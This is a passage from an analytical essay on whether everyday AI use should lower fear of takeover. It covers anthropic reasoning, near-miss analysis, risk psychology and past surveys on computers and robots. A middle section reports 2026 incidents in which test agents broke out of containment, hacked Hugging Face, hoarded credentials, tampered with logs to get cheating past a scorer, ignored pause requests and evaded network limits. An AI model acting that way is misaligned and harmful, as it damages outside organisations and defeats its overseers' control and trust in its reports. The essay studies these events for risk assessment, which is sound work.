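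The anthropic shadow arises only under unusual assumptions. Crisford finds that it arises if there are very many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. He sees no good reason for such a narrow comparison. In the discussion under Eli Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden works through a case with two planets. Surviving one period lowers the probability that the risk is the higher of two possible values from 50% to 38.5% under the self-sampling assumption, compared with 35.7% in an ordinary calculation, so survival is only slightly weaker evidence for the lower risk.

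Thomas's argument depends on the principle that people should normally match their confidence to the chances they know, which he defends at length in *Doomsday and objective chance* (2021). He expects some philosophers to dispute how he applies it. But his critics would need a rule under which survival is not evidence, and the standard rules don't imply that. The earlier arithmetic about quiet years therefore needs no correction for the shadow, though survival is no stronger evidence than that arithmetic showed.

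### Takeovers that leave witnesses

Even if Thomas were wrong, the shadow would apply to only some takeovers. A takeover needn't kill anyone, and people who had permanently lost control could still know it. If there were a 90% chance that a takeover would leave people able to look back on it, and P were one half, the model of Ćirković and colleagues would give an underestimate by a factor of 1.06, compared with 5.5 for the eruption.

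A gradual handover would also be hard to observe because it would look like everyday automation. A government won't find out whether it can still remove AI from its military unless it tries.

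## What near misses add to the record

Premise 1 of the reassuring argument, that AI systems are in wide use and no takeover has occurred, is true. But the record also includes incidents in 2026 in which AI agents under test broke into the computers of real organisations. Anyone who relies on premise 2 has to decide whether these incidents are the early signs we would expect if a takeover were likely.

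### Learning from events that stop short of disaster

Airlines and nuclear power stations have few disasters to learn from. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, studied how organisations learn in this position. An organisation can examine each rare event in far more detail than usual, or imagine what else could have happened and treat those outcomes as extra experience. Near misses suit both methods, but they are ambiguous. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the airline has evidence that collisions are a real threat and also that its pilots can avoid them. March and colleagues also warn that an organisation's need for its members to agree on what an event meant can conflict with the need to interpret it correctly.

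Nuclear engineers quantify near misses through accident precursor analysis, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used since 1979. A precursor is an event that completes part of the route to an accident, such as the failure of one of two backup pumps. For each precursor, engineers estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. The sum of these chances is the number of accidents that the same events would cause on average.

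Suppose a country's reactors have run for a combined 1,000 years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, the yearly risk per reactor could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Now suppose that inspectors recorded 20 near misses in that time, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a meltdown. The expected number of meltdowns is 0.02, or one for every 50,000 years of operation, so the near misses are reassuring. If each had a 1 in 10 chance instead, the expected number would be two, and the country would have been lucky to avoid a meltdown, because it had only a 12% chance of getting through all 20 without one.

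The method works because engineers know which safeguards a reactor has and roughly how often each one fails. Nobody has comparable figures for AI takeover. If one serious agent incident happens each year, the yearly risk of takeover from such incidents is about 1% if each has a 1 in 100 chance of growing into a takeover, but only 0.0001% if the chance is one in a million.

### The agent incidents of 2026

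In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards and intended to keep them off the internet. The models reached the internet anyway, took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company had not intended to release.

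The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The break-in didn't improve their scores. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted, but they had read about a stricter version of the test and kept going.

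OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and wrote up the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and that agents tried, among other things, to tamper with logs to get cheating past the scoring program. OpenAI confined the investigation to 7–13 July, although its own timeline shows agents leaving messages for each other from 12 May.

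Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents on 19 July, and the next day they connected the agents to the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they did so when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that it had already cancelled them.

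On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests.

OpenAI isolated the research model and delayed some of its largest training runs. In September an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

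None of these incidents was a takeover. People stopped the agents and kept the power to decide what to do with them. Several of the incidents happened because someone set up a test wrongly, and in July the agents had been assigned to break into software, though not Hugging Face's.

Hugging Face suffered a real break-in in the July incident, so the incident could be a near miss only for something larger. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines near misses as events in which chance helped to avert failure. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to pass a test, and luck doesn't seem to be what kept them from gaining lasting control of anything. "Precursor" is therefore the safer word, though it still assumes that the incident completed part of a route to takeover.

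Nobody knows how many smaller incidents there have been. In *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, Shrishak (2023) complained that catalogues of AI incidents rely on media reports, and recommended that AI developers report near misses, as people in aviation do. Most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

### Early signs or ordinary security failures

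OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. On this reading, the incident matters because agents took dangerous actions that no human had directed. Some noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and went ahead. Some also stopped their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Writers on AI takeover have long predicted this behaviour, because access helps with almost any goal.

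However, the agents did not act as a unified force. They got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause, and at least one declined to take part. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, found the agent fairly cautious and said it "wasn't trying to break things".

The other reading is that a company ran hazardous tests in a badly guarded environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Companies have long had such failures and know how to fix them. After this breach, people found the intruders, shut them out and published what had happened, as security teams are supposed to do.

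"Found and contained" is a little generous to OpenAI, because Hugging Face publicly disclosed the incident three days before OpenAI noticed anything. In the meantime, the agents got back into OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster.

The two readings can both be true because they answer different questions. A broken fence may explain how a dog got out, but not why it killed a neighbour's sheep. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to give AI systems the intended goals) as of security. OpenAI admitted to missed warnings as well as to its models' remarkable abilities, though a company may prefer to talk about the abilities.

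Further investigation could show how much weight each reading deserves. If the behaviour appears only when a model faces an impossible task in a leaky test environment, better tests would largely fix it. If it also appears in ordinary work, or returns after developers have trained against it, the case for reading it as an early sign is stronger. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one training run, which suggests that training encouraged it. The Decoder reports that, to settle such questions, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data. Little of this was possible in six days at OpenAI's offices.

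### How far an incident should move a belief

A world is "takeover-prone" if AI systems, built as they are now, would eventually take over. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that our world is takeover-prone. She thinks an incident like the one in July had a 90% chance of happening by now if it is, and a 50% chance if it isn't, since careless testing could produce one anyway. These numbers are invented to show how the update works.

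The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 1.8:9, and her probability rises from 10% to about 17%. She should be noticeably more worried than before, but still think a takeover-prone world is unlikely.

As with the householder's clean floor, the absence of such an incident should have lowered her probability. The ratio would have been 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2, and her probability would have fallen to about 2%.

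Other inputs give very different answers:

| Chance of the incident in a takeover-prone world | Chance otherwise | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 6% |

Someone who thinks well-meaning machines would almost never break into a stranger's servers belongs in the top row. A security specialist who expects any capable hacking program to escape from a badly guarded test belongs in the third row, and has learned almost nothing about takeover. The bottom row, though it may seem perverse, could fit someone who expects a treacherous turn. To that person, a clumsy break-in to raise a test score is slight evidence that the systems are not waiting for a better time to act.

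Both sides can agree that a takeover-prone world would probably produce such incidents. They disagree mostly about how often a safe world would (the second column).

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are related, because the companies use similar training methods and similar tests, and one company's disclosure prompts others to look harder at their own logs. If a second incident was almost certain in either kind of world once the first had happened, it adds almost no evidence. Four independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, would have a combined ratio of 10.5 and would raise the 10% belief to 54%. The right combined ratio for these four is probably much closer to 1.8.

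We also have to weigh the incidents together with the quiet years. Four years without a takeover are 0.66 times as likely under a hazard of 10% a year as under one of 0.1%. If an incident like July's is 1.8 times as likely under the higher hazard, the combined ratio is about 1.19, which raises a 10% belief in the higher hazard to about 12%. With these numbers, one serious incident slightly outweighs the reassurance from four years of consumer chatbots.

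### How people misread near misses

Few people do this arithmetic after a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley proposed that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. In one of their experiments, participants rated a manager as highly when the manager's decisions led to a near miss as when they led to a success, and lower when they led to a failure, according to Sundali, Safford and Croson (2012), in *The impact of near-miss events on betting behavior*.

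In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm. All of them knew that a severe storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels, but only one group read about earlier near misses, in which the rover had come through storms unharmed. Three quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others, and they were more comfortable with the same risk. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen later described the result in "How to Avoid Catastrophe" (2011), an article in *Harvard Business Review*.

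A 2011 study of hurricanes found a similar effect. People were less likely to buy flood insurance for a house that had escaped damage in a hurricane, and less likely to evacuate one that had survived earlier storms. Risk professionals, despite their training, took fewer precautions after a near miss, as did members of the public, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011).

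The way people hear about a near miss can reverse its effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested this with scenarios about a household facing a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig in a storm's path. They compared "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters that didn't happen, with "vulnerable" ones, which people see as disasters that almost happened. After a resilient near miss, participants underestimated the next danger and took more risks. Telling participants how nearly the event had caused harm counteracted this and made them more willing to take precautions. In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains that a near miss seems to change how dangerous a hazard feels, rather than how likely people think it is.

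Not all the research shows that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them, although an article published by AIHA, an association for workplace health specialists, calls it "unequivocal" on this point. *Near-Miss Deterrence* reports two experiments, with 2,049 participants, in which people who had cheated and narrowly escaped punishment cheated less afterwards. After Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996, researchers looked for signs that residents took the next storm less seriously and found none. The distinction between resilient and vulnerable near misses may explain why the cheaters cheated less, since they knew how close they had come to punishment.

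Participants in the rover experiment knew that the risk was 40%, so they could learn nothing about it from the earlier storms, and taking comfort from them was a mistake. Nobody knows the risk of AI takeover, so surviving a danger is some evidence that the risk is smaller than people feared, as the arithmetic of quiet years shows. It may therefore be reasonable to find some reassurance in an incident that people contained, but it is a mistake to ignore what the incident revealed about how often agents will try to get out.

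### Feynman on the space shuttle

The best-known account of this error concerns the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were meant to seal. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, "Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle" (1986).

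Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 24 flights before the Challenger disaster were weak evidence about which figure was right. The chance of completing them all without a loss was 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were. Someone who initially gave the two figures even odds should therefore have lowered the probability that the engineers were right only from 50% to 44%.

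On several of the flights, however, hot gas had eroded the O-rings. The designers hadn't expected erosion, so Feynman took it as a sign that something was wrong. Officials instead treated the flights' safe return as evidence that erosion was acceptable. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that engineers use that term when a structure carries its intended load without any damage. If a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. He compared the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

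NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle *Columbia*, which it lost in 2003 after foam struck the craft during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on at least seven earlier launches without causing a disaster, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Tinsley finds that near misses precede many man-made disasters, though this doesn't show that most near misses lead to disaster, since nobody holds an inquiry into the ones that came to nothing. The foam and the damaged rings were still worth investigating, because engineers could see how each might destroy a shuttle.

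OpenAI had a smaller version of the same problem in the days before the Hugging Face attack. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out one of its internal services. The security team closed a known gap and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the agents' message board. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Another team had noticed such activity in late May, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know how significant it was and repaired the service before they understood what the agents had been using it for.

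## How everyday use shapes judgement of rare dangers

A daily chatbot user's worry about AI depends on what has happened to her, what she has read and how she feels about the product, not on a calculation of likelihood ratios. Psychologists have studied all of these influences, mostly in research on gambles, cars and nuclear power, and not all of them make people calmer.

### Rare events in small samples

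People can learn about a risk from a description or from their own experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two by offering 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of options that paid or cost small sums of money. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw only two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see sample results before making a choice that counted.

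In one problem, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average (a loss of 3.2 points). Only 36% of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled the outcomes by pressing buttons. Over six problems, the groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. Students chose as if rare events were more likely than they were after reading the odds, and less likely after sampling. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

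Much of the gap comes from small samples. The typical student looked at only 15 results per problem, about seven for each button, so many never saw the rare outcome. If an event has a 1% chance of happening in each trial, the chance of never seeing it in 50 trials is 0.99^50, or 61%. The other 39% of people see it at least once, which makes it look at least twice as common as it is. The average frequency across everyone is still 1%, but most people never see the event. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

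The students also gave more weight to recent results. Predictions based on the second half of a student's sample were correct for 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare event is unlikely to be among the latest results, so people may neglect it even if they have seen it.

Critics have questioned whether this is a mistake in judgement. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that the gap comes from sampling error (discussed in Barron and Ursino, 2013, *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*). A student who never saw the large loss may have summed up her evidence correctly, but that evidence was misleading. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that small samples were the largest cause. However, some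 of the gap remained when the samples closely matched the true odds. The gap was also smaller than the 2004 experiment suggested, at about 10 or 13 percentage points depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and much smaller when both were risky.

Regular users of AI probably become good judges of common faults, such as invented facts, but poor judges of rare ones. Using AI gives them no direct experience of takeover, because none has happened. A user who has had a thousand good conversations with AI may still feel that each one tested its safety.

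*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people tend to overestimate how often rare causes of death kill. This is compatible with people underrating other rare dangers if they learn about unusual deaths mainly from reports, which is how non-users learn about AI. Users have both reports and experience, and the order in which they get them may matter. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff) cites experiments in which a warning had less influence after a run of safe experiences than at the start. If this carries over to AI, someone who first hears about takeover after two years of using ChatGPT will take it less seriously than someone who heard about it before starting.

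### Seat belts and the single trip

In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked why so few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. They estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Motorists who don't buckle up save a little effort and almost always arrive unharmed, so each safe trip reinforces the habit. Those who do wear a belt accept a small discomfort and usually see no benefit.

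The risk looks different over a lifetime. An average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years. The chance of at least one disabling injury over that time is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 = 0.33

and the chance of dying in an accident is about 1%. The motorist and the safety official can both be right, since a belt is very unlikely to help on today's trip and quite likely to help at some point in fifty years.

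Slovic and colleagues tested whether the longer view would change people's minds by giving 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip or the lifetime figures. About 10% of the single-trip group thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more. Support for compulsory belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. The experiment was small and measured only intentions. The single-trip group also read a short argument against belts, and the lifetime group read one for them, so the figures may not explain the whole difference.

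The paper also describes a game in which players managed a farm and could insure it against several hazards. Every policy cost $500, and the expected loss was the same for each hazard. When a hazard had a 25% chance of costing $1,980, 73% of players insured against it. When it had a 0.2% chance of costing $247,500, enough to lose the farm, only 33% did. The players gave more weight to how likely a loss was than to how bad it would be. This suggests that describing a takeover in frightening detail will do little to worry people who think it almost impossible.

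Users of AI agents are in a similar position to the motorists, and safe experience can weaken their safeguards as well as reduce their fear. OpenAI's "dots" ask the user to confirm every payment. After several hundred correct payments, a user has seen no benefit from reading the requests and may start approving them unread. A company may drop its own checks for the same reason, and a gradual handover could begin this way.

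The lifetime calculation is harder to repeat for AI takeover. Slovic and colleagues could work out the risk per trip from accident and travel records, but nobody has such records for takeover.

### Familiarity and liking

People may also grow fond of AI just from encountering it often. In "Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure" (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that repeated contact with something is enough to make people like it more. He showed participants invented words and unfamiliar characters up to 25 times and asked them to guess whether each meant something good or bad. The more often they had seen one, the better they expected its meaning to be. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, he also used evidence that people tend to like those they meet often and music they have heard before.

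Liking rises fastest over the first few exposures and then levels off. A 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves plotting liking against exposure found that liking eventually falls, giving the curve an upside-down U shape. People can get tired of a picture, and perhaps of a chatbot's manner too.

These experiments are weak evidence about fear of AI. Unlike an invented word, a chatbot can help, annoy or mislead the person using it, and her opinion of it probably depends much more on that than on how often she has seen it. Liking something also doesn't mean judging it safe, since many people like motorcycles and know that they are dangerous. Some psychologists think that repetition mainly makes a thing stand out, which would strengthen whatever feelings people already have about it, including bad ones. If they are right, constant news about AI could make a nervous person more nervous.

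### Useful, and therefore safe

Liking a technology seems to affect how people judge its risks. Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that people who liked a technology tended to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, while people who disliked it tended to do the opposite. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both risks and benefits by consulting their overall feeling about the thing, because this is quicker than weighing the evidence. Psychologists call this shortcut the affect heuristic.

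If people judge risks and benefits by their overall feeling about something, they should do so more when they are in a hurry. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and mobile phones, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds for each rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Mobile phones were one of the few exceptions, with a slightly stronger inverse relationship among the students who weren't hurried.

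In a second experiment, more than 200 students rated three technologies before and after reading a short text about each. One text described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning its benefits. After reading it, students' average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10, and their average rating of the benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Across all the texts, however, only about half of the ratings that a text was meant to change did change as intended. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

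Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and found the same general pattern. However, reading that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it riskier. They add that neither experiment proved that feelings produce the link. People may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

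Whatever the cause, someone whose chatbot saves her an hour a day may come to think AI is less dangerous in general, including in ways unrelated to the time she saves. Her inference is sometimes sound, since a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes about medicines is both more useful and safer. But an agent that can run a company's accounts unaided is more useful and could also do more damage. If the threshold hypothesis is true, the most useful systems may also be the closest to the threshold, and people would then feel safest with the systems that deserve the most caution.

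### Dread and the unknown

"Perception of Risk" (1987), an article in *Science* by Paul Slovic, describes what lies behind the single risk ratings discussed so far. Slovic and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many qualities, such as whether the danger was new and whether those exposed could control it. The qualities tended to fall into two groups. Slovic called these "dread risk", which covers hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and "unknown risk", which covers hazards that seem new, hard to observe and slow to show their harm. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both, bicycles scored low on both, and microwave ovens seemed unfamiliar but caused little dread.

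Dread was more closely connected with how risky the public thought a hazard was. For example, people see cancer as riskier than accidents because they dread it more, according to a summary from the Stanford Center on Longevity.

Using AI should make it less unknown. In 1978 Slovic and colleagues pointed out that people had no first-hand experience of nuclear power's safety and relied on news media, which covered breakdowns more than ordinary days. Chatbot users see the ordinary days for themselves, so they learn what the program can do and where it goes wrong, although they still can't see how it arrives at an answer.

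Using chatbots doesn't make a takeover any less catastrophic or irreversible, so a user may stop worrying about the chatbot on her phone and remain as afraid of takeover as before. But use could reduce her dread indirectly by giving her a sense of control, since she decides what to ask and can close the window whenever she likes. Slovic and colleagues noted that drivers see the risks of driving as under their own control, and that between 75% and 90% of drivers in various countries thought themselves better than average. A chatbot user might likewise feel in control of AI in general, even though she controls only her own conversation.

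Slovic compared different hazards at a single point in time and did not follow people as a hazard became familiar. His findings suggest that using AI could reduce fear of it by making it less strange, but they don't prove that it does.

### When use makes people more afraid

Experience can also frighten people, most obviously when something goes wrong. Hertwig and Wulff describe the "hot-stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on any stove lid again, even a cold one. People who lived through the Great Depression took fewer financial risks afterwards. In both cases a single bad experience outweighed many good ones, whereas most students did the reverse with the buttons.

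This caution often fades if people have to keep facing the risk. Drivers are less likely to speed in the two months after a severe crash, then return to their old habits as they make more safe trips. Chatbots are easier to avoid than driving. Someone who loses a client because a chatbot invented a figure may never use one again, and so miss the good experiences that might have reassured her.

Departures like hers would also distort a survey. Suppose 100 people start using AI, another 100 don't, and 40 in each group are worried. Twenty of the users, including eight who were already worried, have a bad experience and quit, and all twenty are now worried. Of the 80 people still using AI, 32 are worried, or 40%. Of the 120 who aren't using it, 60 are worried, or 50%. A pollster would find that users are less worried than non-users, even though using AI calmed nobody and raised the number of worried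 people from 80 to 92.

A chatbot's error may raise one fear about AI and lower another. A lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing court cases has good reason to worry about false information, but she may also conclude that such an unreliable program could never take over anything.

Seeing AI do more than expected could have the opposite effect. Someone who thought of chatbots as better autocomplete may watch an agent finish a day's work in ten minutes and realise that she had underestimated what machines can do. If she believes that danger begins at some level of ability, she has reason to think that level is closer than she had supposed. This is more speculative than the hot-stove effect, and in the experiments on the affect heuristic, people who read about a technology's benefits rated its risks lower, which suggests the reverse. Her reaction probably depends largely on whether she sees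 the agent as something that works for her or as something that could replace or overpower her.

### What each influence predicts for surveys

Several of these influences would make AI users calmer than non-users. A selection effect would do the same if people who were never much afraid of AI were the first to try it. A gap between users and non-users therefore can't show which influence caused it, or whether using AI changed anyone's mind. More detailed results could show this, because the influences differ in which fears they affect and when.

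| Influence | What surveys should find if it is strong | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from small samples | Users worry less about rare disasters but not about common errors; worry jumps after a bad event and then fades | Worry about rare disasters stays the same as uneventful use builds up |
| Mere exposure | People warm to AI soon after they first encounter it, even if it doesn't help them, and the heaviest users may cool again | Only people who find AI helpful warm to it |
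| Affect heuristic | People who find AI useful rate all its risks lower, including unrelated ones | People who find AI useful worry less only about harms they can check for themselves |
| Less unfamiliarity, same dread | Users find AI less strange and worry less about everyday products, but fear takeover as much as before | Fear of takeover falls as fast as other worries |
| Bad experiences | People who have stopped using AI are more worried than those who never started | Former users are no more worried than people who never started |
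| Surprise at ability | Fear of takeover rises after people first use a much more capable system | People who were surprised by what AI can do are no more afraid afterwards |
| Selection effect | Future users were already calmer before they started, and use changes little | Users and non-users were equally worried beforehand |

Asking people specifically about takeover would help most to separate these explanations. If people judge from small samples or rely on the affect heuristic, using AI should make them less afraid of takeover. If their dread is unchanged, use should make no difference, and if AI's ability surprises them, it should make them more afraid. To distinguish any of these explanations from a selection effect, pollsters need to question the same people before and after they start using AI, and keep questioning those who stop.

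## Fear of computers, robots and self-driving cars as they came into use

Researchers asked people how they felt about computers, robots and self-driving cars as each spread, so the histories of these technologies are a first test of these predictions. Users may have become less afraid than non-users, and the population as a whole may have become less afraid as use grew, but either can happen without the other.

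### Computers

People feared artificial workers before any existed. In *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", Čapek has factory-made labourers rebel and kill almost all humans. Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories in 1940, thought readers had come to expect this plot. He called the expectation that an artificial creature will turn on its maker the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, and considered it irrational. In his stories, engineers design robots to avoid harming people, but much of the public still fears them. When social scientists began asking people about computers, most knew thinking machines only from fiction.

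Robert Lee surveyed Americans in 1963 and published the results in 1970. He found that people saw the computer as a beneficial tool, and also that it disturbed them as an "awesome thinking machine". The two attitudes were unrelated, so people who thought the computer was useful were about as likely to find it frightening as people who didn't.

Experience could therefore change one attitude without changing the other, since a clerk who uses a computer soon learns whether it is useful but not whether machines will one day think for themselves.

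*The computer and you* (Spinrad, 1965) reports a survey in which some computer users feared that computers would harm their thinking and make science less beautiful. The heaviest users were also the most convinced that they would use computers more in future. Using computers may have made them enthusiastic, or they may have been enthusiastic from the start.

About a decade later, Ahl (1976), in *The Best of Creative Computing Volume 1*, found most people "remarkably optimistic" about what computers could do for education, law and other fields. In results printed by Creative Computing (1976), 91.6% of adults agreed that nobody could escape the influence of computers, but only 37.4% agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, while 50.3% disagreed. Young people were no calmer than adults, although they had grown up with computers. They were more divided on whether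 computers dehumanise society, with 39.9% agreeing and 30.5% disagreeing.

*A survey of attitudes toward computers*, an Australian follow-up to Lee's survey, found more negative attitudes than Lee had. It reports much concern that computers would take jobs and dehumanise people, and unease about the control computers could have over people's lives. Computers had become far more common since 1963, so these worries should have shrunk if use alone calmed people. But Australians may always have been more worried than Americans, and there is no earlier Australian survey to check this against.

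In the 1980s and 1990s psychologists studied a narrower fear called computer anxiety, which is unease about using a computer, such as the worry that one will break it or look foolish. Chua, Chen and Wong (1999) combined the results of earlier studies and found that people with more computer experience were less anxious. They couldn't establish how strong the relationship was, partly because researchers had used incompatible questionnaires to measure anxiety. It is also unclear whether experience reduces anxiety, since anxious people avoid computers and so gain less experience.

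Even if practice cures computer anxiety, we can infer little from that about the second of Lee's attitudes. Someone who no longer worries about pressing the wrong key may still worry about a machine that makes decisions for her.

No pollster asked the public about that second attitude in the same words every year as computers spread. The closest substitute is a newspaper study, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found over 8,000. They paid three people to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was about AI and mark which hopes and fears from a list appeared in it, including the fear that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems.

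Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Worry about jobs also rose sharply towards the end of the period. Worry that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, after the industry failed to deliver what it promised, and later shrank.

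Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of worry about control in thirty years, or about eight a year, so the rise they report is based on few cases. They counted a mention if just one of the three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. They did find a similar rise in Reddit posts that mentioned artificial intelligence between 2010 and 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend was limited to one newspaper. But they identified those posts with a program trained on the *Times* paragraphs, so the two results aren't fully independent.

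Newspapers also reflect what journalists find worth printing, which may differ from what their readers fear. Still, worry about losing control of AI became more common in print over those thirty years, even as computers reached almost every desk, probably because the meaning of "AI" kept changing. The subjects most closely linked with it in the *Times* included space weapons in the late 1980s, chess in the late 1990s and driverless vehicles after 2010. People grew used to each machine, stopped thinking of it as AI and began to worry about newer ones.

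### Robots

The Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion poll, asked about robots in 2012, 2014 and 2017. Gnambs and Appel (2019), in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, analysed the answers of 80,396 people in 27 countries. Interviewers first described a robot as a machine that helps with everyday tasks without constant guidance, for example as a cleaner, a factory co-worker or a rescuer after a disaster. This reduced the risk that people would answer with *The Terminator* in mind.

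The table gives the average answers on scales from 0 to 9, where higher numbers are more favourable.

| Attitude | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General view of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| Comfort with a robot's help at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| Comfort with a robot performing surgery on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Comfort with robots caring for elderly or infirm people | not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
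| Comfort with travelling in a driverless car | not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

Europeans liked robots in general but became less keen on them over the five years. Comfort with robots at work fell the most, and nearly all of that fall came after 2014. Comfort with robot surgeons and driverless cars rose slightly from a very low level.

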